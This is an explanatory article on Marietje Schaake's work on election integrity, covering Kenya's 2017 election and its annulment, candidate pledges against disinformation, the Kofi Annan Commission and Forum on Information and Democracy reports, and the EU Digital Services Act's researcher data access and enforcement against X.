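# Marietje Schaake on AI, platforms and the integrity of democratic elections

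## Who is Marietje Schaake, and what did she see in Kenya's 2017 election?

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch politician and writer on technology policy. She represented the liberal party Democrats 66 in the European Parliament from 2009, when she was 30, until 2019. Much of her work there concerned human rights and trade, and she spent years pressing for export controls on European surveillance software. She then joined Stanford University, where she has held posts at the Cyber Policy Center and the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed her to his advisory body on AI. Project Syndicate, an opinion site that interviewed her in 2024, lists her as a member of the body's executive committee. She has written columns for the *Financial Times* and the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, and two books, *The Tech Coup* (2024) and *De Machtscode*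 (2026). She has also led an election observation mission and joined several international commissions that deal with elections.

Electoral integrity means that an election is professional, impartial and transparent and respects equal suffrage, from preparation to result. An election can therefore lack integrity even if the declared winner got the most votes, which is important in Kenya's case. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. A platform is an online service, such as a social network, video site or search engine, that carries and ranks other people's content.

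In *The Tech Coup*, Schaake (2024) argues that technology companies have fought off regulation and begun to take power from governments. The "coup" she describes is mostly slow and happens through contracts. According to *Book Review* by C4DT, a research centre at the Swiss university EPFL, she argues that governments outsource critical functions to companies that often escape scrutiny by claiming intellectual property. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she said that American conversations about technology and democracy quickly turn to social media, disinformation and foreign interference. She thinks those matter, but she wrote the book to show a systemic power grab that is often hard to see.

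Schaake opens the book with a man she calls Ali, whom Iranian police arrested during protests over the disputed 2009 presidential election. He escaped and phoned his mother to say he was safe, but the authorities traced the call. European companies had sold regimes like Iran's the tools for such tracking. According to HotTopics' *Book review*, the book also contains a case study of Kenya's 2017 election and the French company involved in it. In a foreword to the Dutch edition, *De tech coup* (Atlas Contact, 2025), Schaake blames YouTube and Meta for no longer keeping out lies about the 2020 US election.

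Kenya's 2017 election is the one Schaake knows best firsthand, because Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, appointed her chief observer of the EU's mission there.

### How Kenya identified voters and sent results

Violence after Kenya's 2007 election killed more than 1,300 people and displaced 600,000, according to Jerving (2017), *Did international monitors get it wrong on the Kenyan election?* Political parties then called for biometric voter registration. By 2017 the opposition National Super Alliance (NASA) was the loudest advocate of more technology. Its candidate, Raila Odinga, believed that manipulation of the count had denied him victory in 2007 and 2013.

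The electoral commission, known as the IEBC, therefore ran the vote of 8 August through an integrated electronic system, with Safran Morpho of France as supplier. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report, Republic of Kenya, General Elections 2017* (2018) allows a fairly exact reconstruction of how it worked:

1. At the polling station an electronic device checked the voter's biometric data. If it found no match, staff could look the voter up by name and ID number, and had to record this on a paper form.
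2. After the polls closed, staff counted the paper ballots and wrote the presidential result on a form, the 34A, in view of party agents and observers.
3. They typed the figures into the device, scanned the form, and sent both. Where the network was weak, the software let them send the typed figures alone.
4. Constituency officials added up the paper 34As on a second form, the 34B. The national tallying centre in Nairobi added up the 34Bs.

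So each polling station sent out its results in two forms. The typed figures were public and arrived quickly, but they were unofficial, and only the slower paper forms had legal force. The commission did little to explain the difference.

The commission also had little time, because its commissioners took office in January 2017, less than eight months before the vote. A public trial of results transmission took place from 47 locations six days before polling, but nobody tested the system under field conditions. At the end of July, Chris Msando, a senior manager of the commission's technology, was tortured and murdered. Passanti and Pommerolle (2023), who studied the election technology, record rumours that linked his death to his authority over the servers that processed results.

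### The statement of 10 August

Schaake gave her assessment two days after the vote and one day before the commission declared a presidential winner. In the EU Election Observation Mission's press release, *Democratic commitment demonstrated by the people of Kenya* (2017), she described the election as orderly and calm. She told candidates and their supporters to accept that losing is a natural part of democratic competition, and to take any complaint to the courts. She also saw "a fundamental lack of trust" in the institutions and said that election technology could not replace trust. By then, the opposition coalition NASA had alleged hacking. The mission called the allegations serious, asked for serious scrutiny, and left it to the commission to finish the tally transparently.

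The release contains neither the words "free and fair" nor any judgement on whether the totals were right. But according to Jerving, the international missions' preliminary reports mentioned no signs of central or local manipulation, and a listener could easily conclude from this that the election had been clean.

### Annulment and rerun

On 11 August the commission declared President Uhuru Kenyatta the winner with 54.27% of the vote to Odinga's 44.74%, a margin of about 1.4 million votes. It had not yet published all the forms behind that result. About 30,000 of the 40,883 polling station forms had gone online on 9 August, but the rest appeared slowly, with the last published on 25 August, a week after the deadline for challenging the result in court. The constituency forms came out two days before the deadline.

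The count of rejected ballots shows how much damage it can do to leave an odd figure unexplained. The typed figures contained 406,249 rejected ballots, a suspiciously large number and far more than the official forms contained. The EU Election Observation Mission found that staff in 677 polling stations had typed the number of registered voters into the field for rejected ballots, which the software had no rule to prevent. That explains almost 290,000 of the surplus. It looks like a clerical error, but a voter watching the numbers in August had no way of knowing that, and NASA was telling its supporters that a computer had made the figures up.

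NASA petitioned the Supreme Court, which annulled the presidential election on 1 September by four votes to two, with a seventh judge ill. Kenya's constitution requires elections to be "simple, accurate, verifiable, secure, accountable and transparent", and the majority held the results process to that standard. It found illegalities, irregularities and systemic failings in the institution, but no criminal intent by any individual. It did not find that Odinga had won. No party had asked for a recount, and the court's 14-day limit for such cases would hardly have allowed one. During the case, the court ordered the commission to give access to its servers. The commission did not comply, which contributed to the annulment, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2017) on the rerun.

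The rerun of 26 October was technically much better. The commission dropped the typed figures, partly because a court had added candidates to the ballot and the supplier said it had no time to reprogram the devices. Polling stations sent only scanned forms, and the commission put practically all of them online before it declared the result. It gave party agents read-only access to the system and later published the identification data for every polling station. Those data showed that devices had identified 96.2% of voters biometrically. They also allowed outsiders to see a problem in Garissa county, where 19 results forms had extra digits that added between 100 and 400 votes each. The commission could not correct these results, because Kenyan courts had ruled that polling station results are final.

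The better data came too late to win back people who had already stopped trusting the commission. Odinga boycotted the election, his supporters blocked polling in 25 constituencies, and police killed protesters. Kenyatta won 98.27% of the vote on a turnout of about 39%, half the August figure.

### Online campaigning and the 29 recommendations

Schaake released the final report on 10 January 2018, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's notice *EU EOM Kenya 2017 Final Report* (2018). The Kenyan government protested at how the report was released, but this procedural complaint does not affect the findings.

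The EU Election Observation Mission's report devotes less than a page to online campaigning. It describes frequent disinformation, some of it well made. Forgers issued a fake statement on the election in the name of the International Republican Institute, an American democracy organisation, and a fake poll appeared on an imitation of the polling firm Ipsos's website. Interviewees claimed that both campaigns used data miners to target voters. Kenya had no data protection law, and the observers heard worries that the ruling party could exploit the state's files on citizens. The country also had no working campaign finance law, so nobody could tell who was paying for much of the material. One example was "The Real Raila", a set of videos predicting chaos if Odinga won. The Nation's *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death* describes the group behind it as still unidentified.

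This thin evidence establishes that disinformation circulated, but shows almost nothing about how many people saw it or whether it changed any votes. In a 2018 blog post, *Carter Center, NDI, EUEOM and other International Observers should follow up on Cambridge Analytica*, AfriCommons complained that the observers' reports had not examined Cambridge Analytica, a British data firm, or Harris Media, an American one. The complaint seems fair, though it is hard to see what the observers could have examined without disclosure rules.

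The mission made 29 recommendations, and three of them bear directly on technology. It asked for:

- election systems that the commission tests well in advance, buys on transparent criteria and submits to independent review;
- a legal duty to publish polling station forms promptly;
- a data protection law.

It addressed all 29 recommendations to Kenyan institutions, and none would put a duty on a platform, though much of Schaake's later work concerns such duties. Kenya had fully carried out only two of the 22 recommendations made by the EU's 2013 mission.

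### Did the observers approve the vote too early?

Odinga said the ruling put on trial observers who had "moved fast to sanitize fraud". Kenyan civil society groups gave Jerving more precise criticisms. Njonjo Mue of the International Commission of Jurists' Kenyan section said that rigging no longer happens at polling stations but during the transmission and tallying of results, so praise for orderly queues missed the point. Andrew Songa of the Kenya Human Rights Commission argued that observers should have waited for the courts to finish before judging the election's credibility. Quartz Africa (2017) added that observers had not seen how the results were transmitted and had accepted the commission's promise to verify them.

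In an email to Jerving, Schaake said that people sometimes expected more of observers than their mandate allowed. One lesson from Kenya, she said, was to manage those expectations, perhaps by explaining the mission's methods more often. Observers had no access to the back end of the electronic systems. Without a data protection law, they also had no legal standard for judging how the commission handled voters' data. In its preliminary report, the mission had already criticised the lack of testing. Other observers pointed out in an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) that they had led the call for candidates to go to court, which then happened.

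The text of 10 August supports Schaake more than her critics. She did not certify the result, and she identified the lack of trust that later undermined the process. The critics have a stronger case on timing. Her team checked a sample of 1,558 polling station forms during August and found missing forms, poor scans and some altered figures, with no pattern that favoured either side. The observers called on the commission in August to finish posting the forms, but the mission published its detailed findings only on 14 September, two weeks after the annulment and far too late to help anyone prepare a petition. Nic Cheeseman, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, suggested to Jerving that missions issue open-ended first statements or wait until the process is over. That seems right for an election whose weak point is the tally.

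### Opacity without proof of fraud

The available evidence suggests that the August result was roughly correct. A Kenyan citizens' network, the Elections Observation Group, had 1,703 observers collect polling station results and projected 54% for Kenyatta and 44.9% for Odinga, with a margin of error of 1.9%. A projection from polling station counts should expose any large change that hackers made during transmission. The EU Election Observation Mission also examined the computer logs that NASA presented as proof of hacking and concluded that they did not prove it. However, the mission could not inspect the August system itself, and it never received the logs and reports it requested from that election.

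So the election was legally invalid because people outside the commission could not check the result in time, although nobody had shown that anyone altered the outcome. The slogan of the period was "fungua server" ("open the server"), and the peer-reviewed article *'Open the Servers'* uses it to argue for electoral transparency as a measure of democracy.

In 2017 Schaake said that technology cannot replace trust and that observers could not see into the system. Both remarks suggest that opacity was the fault, but the stronger claim, that opacity alone can be enough to invalidate an election, came from the Supreme Court. The mission endorsed that claim when it credited the ruling with raising standards. In HotTopics' reading, *The Tech Coup* uses Kenya somewhat differently, as an example of how international corporate interests can shape a country's politics. The record partly supports this.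 The mission found that dependence on private vendors blurred who was responsible for what, and an outside provider still ran the electoral commission's cloud server. But the commission itself, a public institution, withheld the servers from the court.

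## What have she and the commissions around her proposed against election disinformation?

The EU mission's advice on Kenya was addressed to Kenyan institutions. In 2018 Schaake joined the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, which appealed to candidates instead. Its chairs, former NATO secretary-general Anders Fogh Rasmussen and former US secretary of homeland security Michael Chertoff, introduced it in Washington that May as an attempt to end election meddling by Russia and other autocracies, according to Democracy Chronicles' *Transatlantic Election Commission Founded to Focus on Hacking* (2018). The founders thought Western governments were responding half-heartedly. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity* (2018), they hoped to close gaps between political parties, between the American and European approaches, and between policymakers,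 civil society and technology companies.

### A pledge for candidates

Before the European elections of May 2019, Schaake and ten others published the commission's pledge in a letter, *EU must guard against election meddling*, in The Irish Times. Her co-signatories included Rasmussen, Chertoff, Joe Biden and Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia. Candidates who take the pledge promise:

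- not to fabricate, use or spread falsified or stolen material for disinformation or propaganda;
- not to spread doctored audio, video or images that impersonate other candidates, including deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings and images that show people saying or doing what they did not);
- to be open about any use of bot networks, and not to attack opponents with them;
- to maintain cybersecurity and train campaign staff to recognise manipulation;
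- to be transparent about the sources of their campaign money.

The signatories said they started with candidates because governments must respect citizens' rights when they act against disinformation, which tends to make them slower than foreign meddlers, who have no such constraint. A candidate can refuse to use an opponent's stolen emails without any censorship.

Biden took the pledge himself in June 2019, as a presidential candidate, and politicians in Germany, the United Kingdom and Malta also signed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden pushing back more aggressively against Trump with elections pledge*. Donald Trump had just told ABC that he thought he would accept damaging information about an opponent from a foreign government. Signing was easy for Biden, who had helped to promote the pledge, but it drew a clear contrast with Trump. Such a pledge cannot bind politicians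 who refuse it, so the most it can do is probably to show voters who they are.

Ten European political parties made a similar promise in 2024 when they signed the *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The code rules out "falsified, fabricated, doxed or stolen data or material", which is almost the pledge's wording, although it credits a 2023 European Commission recommendation and a 2021 Dutch code rather than the pledge. Signatories could use AI-generated content only if they labelled it clearly.

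One of the ten was the far-right Identity and Democracy party. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) documented AI imagery in its campaign and those of its French and Italian members. The research group AI Forensics found no labels on any of the AI-generated images it examined from French parties that year. Its *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) reported that most AI-generated party content in this year's French municipal elections was still unlabelled, even where it carried a watermark. Experts whose study the Italian news agency ANSA covered in *EP poll not deepfake armageddon some media predicted* (2024) concluded that voluntary agreements had not stopped political deepfakes from circulating. The code may still have restrained some parties that took it seriously, but a party could evidently sign it without changing its conduct.

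### The Kofi Annan Commission and its main finding

Schaake did not sit on the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age. The Kofi Annan Foundation's website and the commission's report, *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020), both list twelve members, and she is not among them. The twelve include Annan, who convened the group in 2018 and died before it began work. The report's acknowledgements do not mention her either, and the biography she supplied to another working group later in 2020 includes no role on the commission. Someone might easily assume she was a member because part of the commission's secretariat was at Stanford, her university.

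The documented link between Schaake and the commissioners is Recommendation 3, which endorses the pledge of the body she did sit on. They misname that body the "Transnational" Commission in their lists of recommendations, though they name it correctly in the chapter on political advertising. Ilves belonged to both groups, which may be why they included the pledge.

The commission's main finding is that social media is "not a cause of large-scale political polarization" but makes it worse. This argument rests mostly on timing, because polarization in the United States has been rising since the 1970s, well before Facebook. Cable news added to it from the 1980s, as did partisan radio after 1987, when the US dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to present contrasting views. The commissioners found that polarization and distrust in other countries also grew mostly out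 of longer trends. They concluded that online manipulation does the most damage where people already distrust their opponents and the press, and they worried most about newer democracies in the Global South.

This evidence is enough to show that social media did not start the problem, but it is much weaker on how far social media has added to it since. The commissioners admitted that research on echo chambers was inconclusive, partly because it is hard to distinguish people who seek out partisan material from people whose feeds push it to them. Two studies of YouTube's recommendations had reached different conclusions, and platforms had withheld the data that might settle the question. The commission's claim that social media "makes it worse" is plausible, but the commission stated it with more confidence than its evidence allowed.

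It rejected the idea that democracies were drowning in disinformation. One study it cites estimated that the average American adult saw and remembered a single fake news article before the 2016 election. In Brazil in 2018, junk news made up only 1.2% of election content on Twitter. But the problem was worse in public WhatsApp groups, where only four of the 50 images Brazilians shared most contained factual information.

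### What became of the commission's recommendations

The commission made 13 recommendations. It endorsed the pledge and tried to strengthen it by urging platforms, in Recommendation 11, to sell advertising only to candidates and parties that had promised to avoid deceptive practices. Its best evidence for pledges was the Abuja Accord of 2015, in which Nigeria's presidential candidates promised not to incite violence. More than 800 people had died around the previous election. The commission calls the accord "a clear success" but offers little evidence that it caused the calmer result, and Annan had helped to bring the accord about. Unlike the pledge that a foundation in Copenhagen circulates, the accord also had a national committee to monitor it and the backing of Christian and Muslim leaders.

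Under Recommendation 8, governments should define political advertising in law and make platforms publish who paid for each ad, how much they paid and whom they targeted. Governments should also set a minimum audience size and ban digital political ads for at least 48 hours before an election.

Much of this is now EU law. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, defines political advertising and requires publishers to disclose the sponsor, the amount spent and any targeting. It limits the personal data that advertisers can use for targeting but sets no minimum audience size, and it leaves silence periods to member states. It also stops providers from rejecting sponsors because they are based in another EU country. Some platforms rejected European party groups for that reason in 2019, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strengthens rules on campaigning ahead of 2024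 elections*.

Google and Meta responded by ending all political advertising in the EU. The commission had not planned for this. It valued online ads because candidates with little money could afford them, and those candidates can no longer buy them from two of the largest sellers.

In Recommendation 9, the commissioners asked governments to compel platforms to share data with academic institutions, under privacy safeguards, so that researchers could audit algorithms and study polarization. They also wanted platforms to label automated accounts and be fined if they didn't. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) later gave researchers a legal right to some platform data. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, compared platforms' practices and found more transparency in places with stronger regulation, which supports the commission's call for legal compulsion.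 But it also found that formal rules do not necessarily give researchers usable data.

Recommendations 12 and 13 rely on the companies to act. Under Recommendation 12, platforms would build early warning systems for disinformation, foreign interference, violence and voter suppression, hire more people who speak local languages, and have humans review content once its virality passes a certain threshold. The commission did not say what that threshold should be, or what a reviewer should do with a post that is false but legal. The DSA now requires very large platforms in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, but it sets no such threshold.

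Recommendation 13 is that platforms form a standing coalition, like those they had formed against terrorism and child exploitation, to detect and limit disinformation and hate speech across their services. The nearest equivalent is *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), from the Munich Security Conference. It covered only AI-generated deception about candidates, officials and voting procedures, and the companies' commitments ran only through 2024. The companies agreed on no metrics. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, the information they later provided often gave outsiders no way to judge what they had done.

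Facebook and Twitter were among the commission's funders, and one member, Alex Stamos, had been Facebook's chief security officer. The foundation maintained that its mix of funders protected the commission's independence. Despite these ties to the platforms, the commissioners criticised them harshly, including for rushing into countries such as Myanmar without considering the danger of violence, and wanted the law to make them hand over data.

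### "How to End Infodemics"

Schaake put more direct pressure on the platforms in September 2020, when she joined the "Real Facebook Oversight Board", a group of about 25 critics who campaigned over Facebook's handling of the coming US election. Facebook's own Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, had not yet started work. The critics had no authority over the company and relied on publicity.

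She was also co-chairing a steering committee for the Forum on Information and Democracy with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who runs the news site Rappler. Eleven organisations had founded the Forum in 2019, following an initiative by Reporters Without Borders. The Forum published "How to End Infodemics" on 12 November 2020 as its *Working Group on Infodemics Policy Framework* (2020). An infodemic is a flood of true and false information during an epidemic. Covid-19 prompted the report, but most of its proposals would apply equally to elections.

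The working group produced 250 proposals and 12 main recommendations, three for each of four problems:

- Platforms are opaque. They should have to disclose how they work, to regulators who are themselves under democratic oversight, with serious penalties for refusal.
- Content moderation is inconsistent. Platforms should follow human rights principles, accept duties of pluralism similar to those of broadcasters, and spend a minimum share of their income on better review.
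- Platform design rewards sensational material. The group proposed an agency to enforce safety standards for software, a ban on conflicts of interest, and more prominence for reliable journalism.
- Private messaging services can work like public media. They should limit mass forwarding, tell users where messages come from, and offer ways to report illegal content and appeal against bans.

Axios' *How to fight a digital "infodemic"* (2020) describes the design proposals as a "digital building code". The comparison is useful because building codes regulate whether a structure is safe, not what people say inside it.

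A team of rapporteurs under Delphine Halgand-Mishra wrote the 250 proposals, drawing on more than 100 contributions, and stated that the steering committee had not formally validated the text. Schaake's own part was the foreword, in which she wrote that leaders in democracies had hoped technology would liberalise societies without explicit safeguards, and that this "was an illusion". She asked for enforceable rules, content moderation under democratic mandates and oversight, and a coalition of democracies to offer an alternative to both privatised and authoritarian control of technology. In *250 recommendations on how to stop "infodemics"*, the Forum on Information and Democracy's launch statement, she said that governance of the digital world "must be wrestled back from private companies and authoritarian states alike".

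### How legally enforced transparency would work

The rapporteurs thought that public debate had focused too much on what platforms take down. They wanted platforms to disclose information about how they moderate content, rank it, target it at particular people, and suggest whom users should connect with. Takedown figures alone give little information, because a false story that is never removed may still reach very few people if the platform ranks it low.

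A country that adopted the scheme would begin with the most influential platforms and put lighter duties on smaller ones. Each platform would publish its rules and evidence of how it applies them, explain what its algorithms are meant to achieve, and disclose its advertisements and its use of personal data. It would also list the content that reached the most people each day in each country. This list might be the most valuable disclosure for an election, because it would show whether a rumour had spread.

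Access would come in three tiers, for users, vetted researchers and regulators. Researchers, including civil society organisations, would get detailed, machine-readable data in a standard format at least once a year, and preferably every quarter, and auditors would check it. A platform that refused could face large fines, a compulsory banner announcing its failure, personal liability for its chief executive or, as a last resort, exclusion from the country's market.

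Detailed data can expose users, as Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data had shown. To reduce this risk, the rapporteurs proposed differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, usually by adding random noise. The results can be accurate for large populations, but the noise distorts them more as groups get smaller, so a campaign aimed at a few thousand voters in one district could be hard to detect.

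### Companies or legislators?

Despite the reports' different tones, both groups wanted laws to force platforms to share data. The Kofi Annan Commission left early warning and cooperation between platforms to the companies, and gave much of the work to politicians, election officials and campaign consultants. The Forum's rapporteurs instead put legislators first. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *250 recommendations on how to stop "infodemics"* (2020) describes the rapporteurs' proposal as a shift from self-regulation to public regulation.

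Schaake's foreword sides firmly with the legislators, and later events mostly support her. A signatory to the 2024 code still used AI imagery, and outsiders could not check compliance with the Tech Accord. But the Kofi Annan Commission's main finding implies a limit to what any platform law can achieve. If polarization comes largely from politicians, partisan media and older social divisions, most of it would remain even if Facebook were perfectly transparent.

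Both groups took seriously the objection that laws against disinformation can end up restricting speech. The Kofi Annan Commission pointed to Germany's NetzDG of 2017, which threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove clearly unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint. That deadline gives companies good reason to delete anything doubtful. Russia and Venezuela had already passed copycat laws. The commissioners also did not want companies to become "arbiters of truth". They defended anonymity, which protects people under repressive governments, so they proposed labeling bots instead of requiring real names.

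The Forum's rapporteurs called direct public regulation of content moderation "far more dangerous" than transparency rules. They added that governments should publish their own requests to platforms. Their case for transparency is good as far as disclosure goes, because a duty to reveal how many people saw a post does not require anyone to decide whether the post is true.

It works less well for some of their other proposals. A duty of pluralism needs somebody to judge which views deserve space, and a system that promotes reliable journalism needs somebody to decide who is reliable. For this the rapporteurs suggested standards such as the Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders had launched, so an organisation behind the Forum would have helped make that decision. The power to exclude platforms from a national market is also dangerous, because it could give a repressive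 government a respectable reason to block them. The Kofi Annan Commission described how Uganda blocked Facebook and Twitter around its 2016 election while it held two presidential candidates under house arrest.

EU lawmakers took up the safer parts of the Forum's programme. The DSA, which they adopted in 2022, includes audits, access for vetted researchers, rights of appeal for users and large fines. They left out the software standards agency, the minimum spending on moderation and the broadcaster-style duty of pluralism.

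## What does she ask of the Digital Services Act and of researchers' access to platform data?

Schaake left the European Parliament before the European Commission proposed the DSA in 2020, so she has followed the law as a commentator. She wants independent people to be able to inspect what platforms' algorithms do. She also wants the Commission to enforce the rules even when the companies or the US government object.

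### Her case, from 2020 to 2025

Schaake (2020) argued for inspecting algorithms before the DSA existed, in an essay for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, titled *Trade secrets shouldn't shield tech companies' algorithms from oversight*. She wanted the proper authorities to be able to look "under the algorithmic hood", and to look harder at companies that process more data or affect the public interest more. She didn't want companies to publish everything, and pointed out that regulators can assess the health effects of Coca-Cola without printing its recipe in a newspaper.

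In a *Financial Times* column, *Tech groups cannot be allowed to hide from scrutiny*, she made a similar case for scientists. Companies were citing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to refuse researchers' requests for data, which she called cynical. She also argued that nobody can test companies' promises of fair and explainable AI without the underlying data.

EU negotiators agreed on the DSA in April 2022. In Stanford News' *Four questions for Marietje Schaake* (2022), she welcomed a binding law because voluntary schemes had not worked well enough. She warned that such laws must be "more than a paper tiger", cited regulators' weak enforcement of the GDPR, and suggested stronger sanctions. She also thought companies might adopt the DSA's rules worldwide to avoid running several systems.

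She was more cautious by September 2024. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting the Tech Coup*, she called the EU's laws steps in the right direction but said it was hard to judge rules that nobody had yet enforced. She expected it to take five to ten years to know whether they had worked. Her deeper complaint was that none directly addressed the companies' power. She also wanted future laws to state principles and leave more discretion to regulators, because detailed rules go out of date. A month later she told Project Syndicate that academics needed more access to data and computing power, so that political debate about technology could be based more on facts.

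By October 2025, enforcement had become her main worry. In the Brookings podcast *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025), she said that EU technology law "needs to be enforced no matter who is pushing back against it". Otherwise, she thought, democratically made laws would lose their legitimacy. She singled out the DSA as the law to watch. The Trump administration opposed it more fiercely than the EU's AI Act, probably because social media is the means of influencing elections and public debate.

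These statements set out a principle but don't specify who counts as a researcher, which data a platform must hand over, or how quickly. The DSA covers some of these details.

### What the law requires of the largest platforms

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, in roughly this order:

1. **Designation.** The Commission designates a service that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The extra duties begin four months later.
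2. **Risk assessment (Article 34).** At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess the systemic risks of its service. These include harm to civic discourse and elections. The company has to consider its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees.
3. **Mitigation (Article 35).** The company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, for example by changing the recommender. Outside auditors check its compliance every year.
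4. **Advertisement archive (Article 39).** The company must keep a public, searchable archive of its ads. It has to show who paid for each one, whom they targeted and how many people it reached, and keep the entry for a year after the ad last ran.
5. **Data access (Article 40).** The company must give data to regulators and to qualified researchers.
6. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

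The law does not define how much harm to an election is too much, or which measures would be enough. The Commission tried to fill this gap in March 2024 with guidelines for the coming European elections. It advised platforms to set up a dedicated team before each election, with staff who know the local language and politics, and to direct users to official voting information. It also advised them to adjust their recommendation systems so that deceptive content spreads less, label political ads and AI-generated material, and review their performance after the vote. A platform could ignore this advice, but would then have to show the Commission that its own measures worked equally well.

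### Could researchers find out whether an algorithm favoured a candidate?

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), they can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. They need not work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Article 40(4) covers internal data, but a national regulator must vet the researchers first. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* notes that this route is also open to researchers at some non-academic institutions.

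The internal route could not work until the Commission had set out the detailed rules in a delegated act. The Commission adopted the act on 2 July 2025 (CELE, *Data Access for Researchers*), and it took effect on 29 October 2025 (European Commission, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025).

Suppose a university team in Bucharest wants to know whether TikTok's recommender favoured one candidate in Romania's presidential election of November 2024. The team needs a measurable definition of "favoured". One reasonable test is whether the recommender showed a candidate's videos to more people than it did rival videos that viewers had liked equally well.

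Public data would give the team each video's views, likes and shares. But views can come from recommendations, searches, paid promotion or bots, and the public totals don't show how many came from each. The totals may also be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!* reported accuracy problems in TikTok's data interface and many faults in the transparency tool that Meta built for the 2024 European elections.

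So the team needs internal data: how often the recommender displayed each video, to what kinds of users, and which signals raised its ranking. It would have to go through these steps:

1. The team looks at what data TikTok holds. According to van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, the delegated act makes platforms and national authorities publish information to support such requests. The team then applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The final decision belongs to the coordinator where the platform has its EU base, which for TikTok is Ireland.
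2. The coordinator vets the team. It can refuse if the researchers don't belong to a research organisation, have commercial interests, hide their funding or cannot keep the data secure. It can also refuse if they ask for more data than their question needs, or if the project has nothing to do with a systemic risk in the EU. An election project should pass that last test easily. But a request for every Romanian user's viewing history would probably fail, while one for daily totals by region and age group has a better chance.
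3. The coordinator sends TikTok a formal request. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, trade secrets in particular. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
4. TikTok provides the data, perhaps only inside a secure system from which the team cannot copy it. The team must publish its results free of charge.

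Schaake's argument about trade secrets matters most at the third step, because a company will naturally regard its ranking signals as secret. The DSA comes fairly close to the middle way she asked for in 2020, since a trade secret can change the form of a request but does not give the company an automatic right to refuse it. The other ground may be the bigger obstacle, because a company cannot hand over records that no longer exist, and the route to internal data opened eleven months too late for an election in 2024.

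Even complete data might not settle whether TikTok was biased. If bots gave a candidate's videos thousands of fake likes, the recommender may have been working as its engineers intended when it spread them. The team would then have found that somebody exploited the system, which is different from bias by TikTok, though Article 34 covers both risks.

Researchers who have studied the law expect difficulties well beyond this example. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, point out that every request under Article 40 depends on the concept of systemic risk, so a regulator who reads it narrowly can exclude much research. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*,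 argue for a broad reading of the concept.

### What the Commission has enforced

The EU published the DSA in 2022, on the day Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, which he renamed X (Peers, 2025, *The Digital Service's Act Main Character*). The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the investigation had stalled, according to *Enforcement of EU's Tech Laws Should Not Be Traded Away* (Windwehr, 2025). So Schaake had good reason to worry in October 2025.

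Less than seven weeks after her podcast appeared, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It gave three grounds:

- X sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of identity, although it did not properly check who was behind the accounts.
- Its advertisement archive was not transparent enough.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted public data. They could no longer collect the data independently, and X's own procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

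X had 60 working days to propose a remedy for the checkmarks and 90, until 28 April 2026, to fix the archive and data access. It submitted a proposal on the checkmarks, according to media reports discussed in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* in March 2026. The institute's media law expert, Matthias Kettemann, took this as evidence that the Commission's procedures work. He described the change as one for "at least" the EU, which is narrower than the worldwide standard Schaake had hoped for in 2022. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

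Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both companies had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case. The company can then answer it or settle by promising changes, as TikTok had already done to avoid a fine over its advertisement archive.

Romania is the most important case for elections. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate who had campaigned heavily on TikTok, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the runoff. The judges objected to the campaign, citing online manipulation and undeclared spending, whereas Kenya's judges in 2017 had objected to a count that outsiders could not check.

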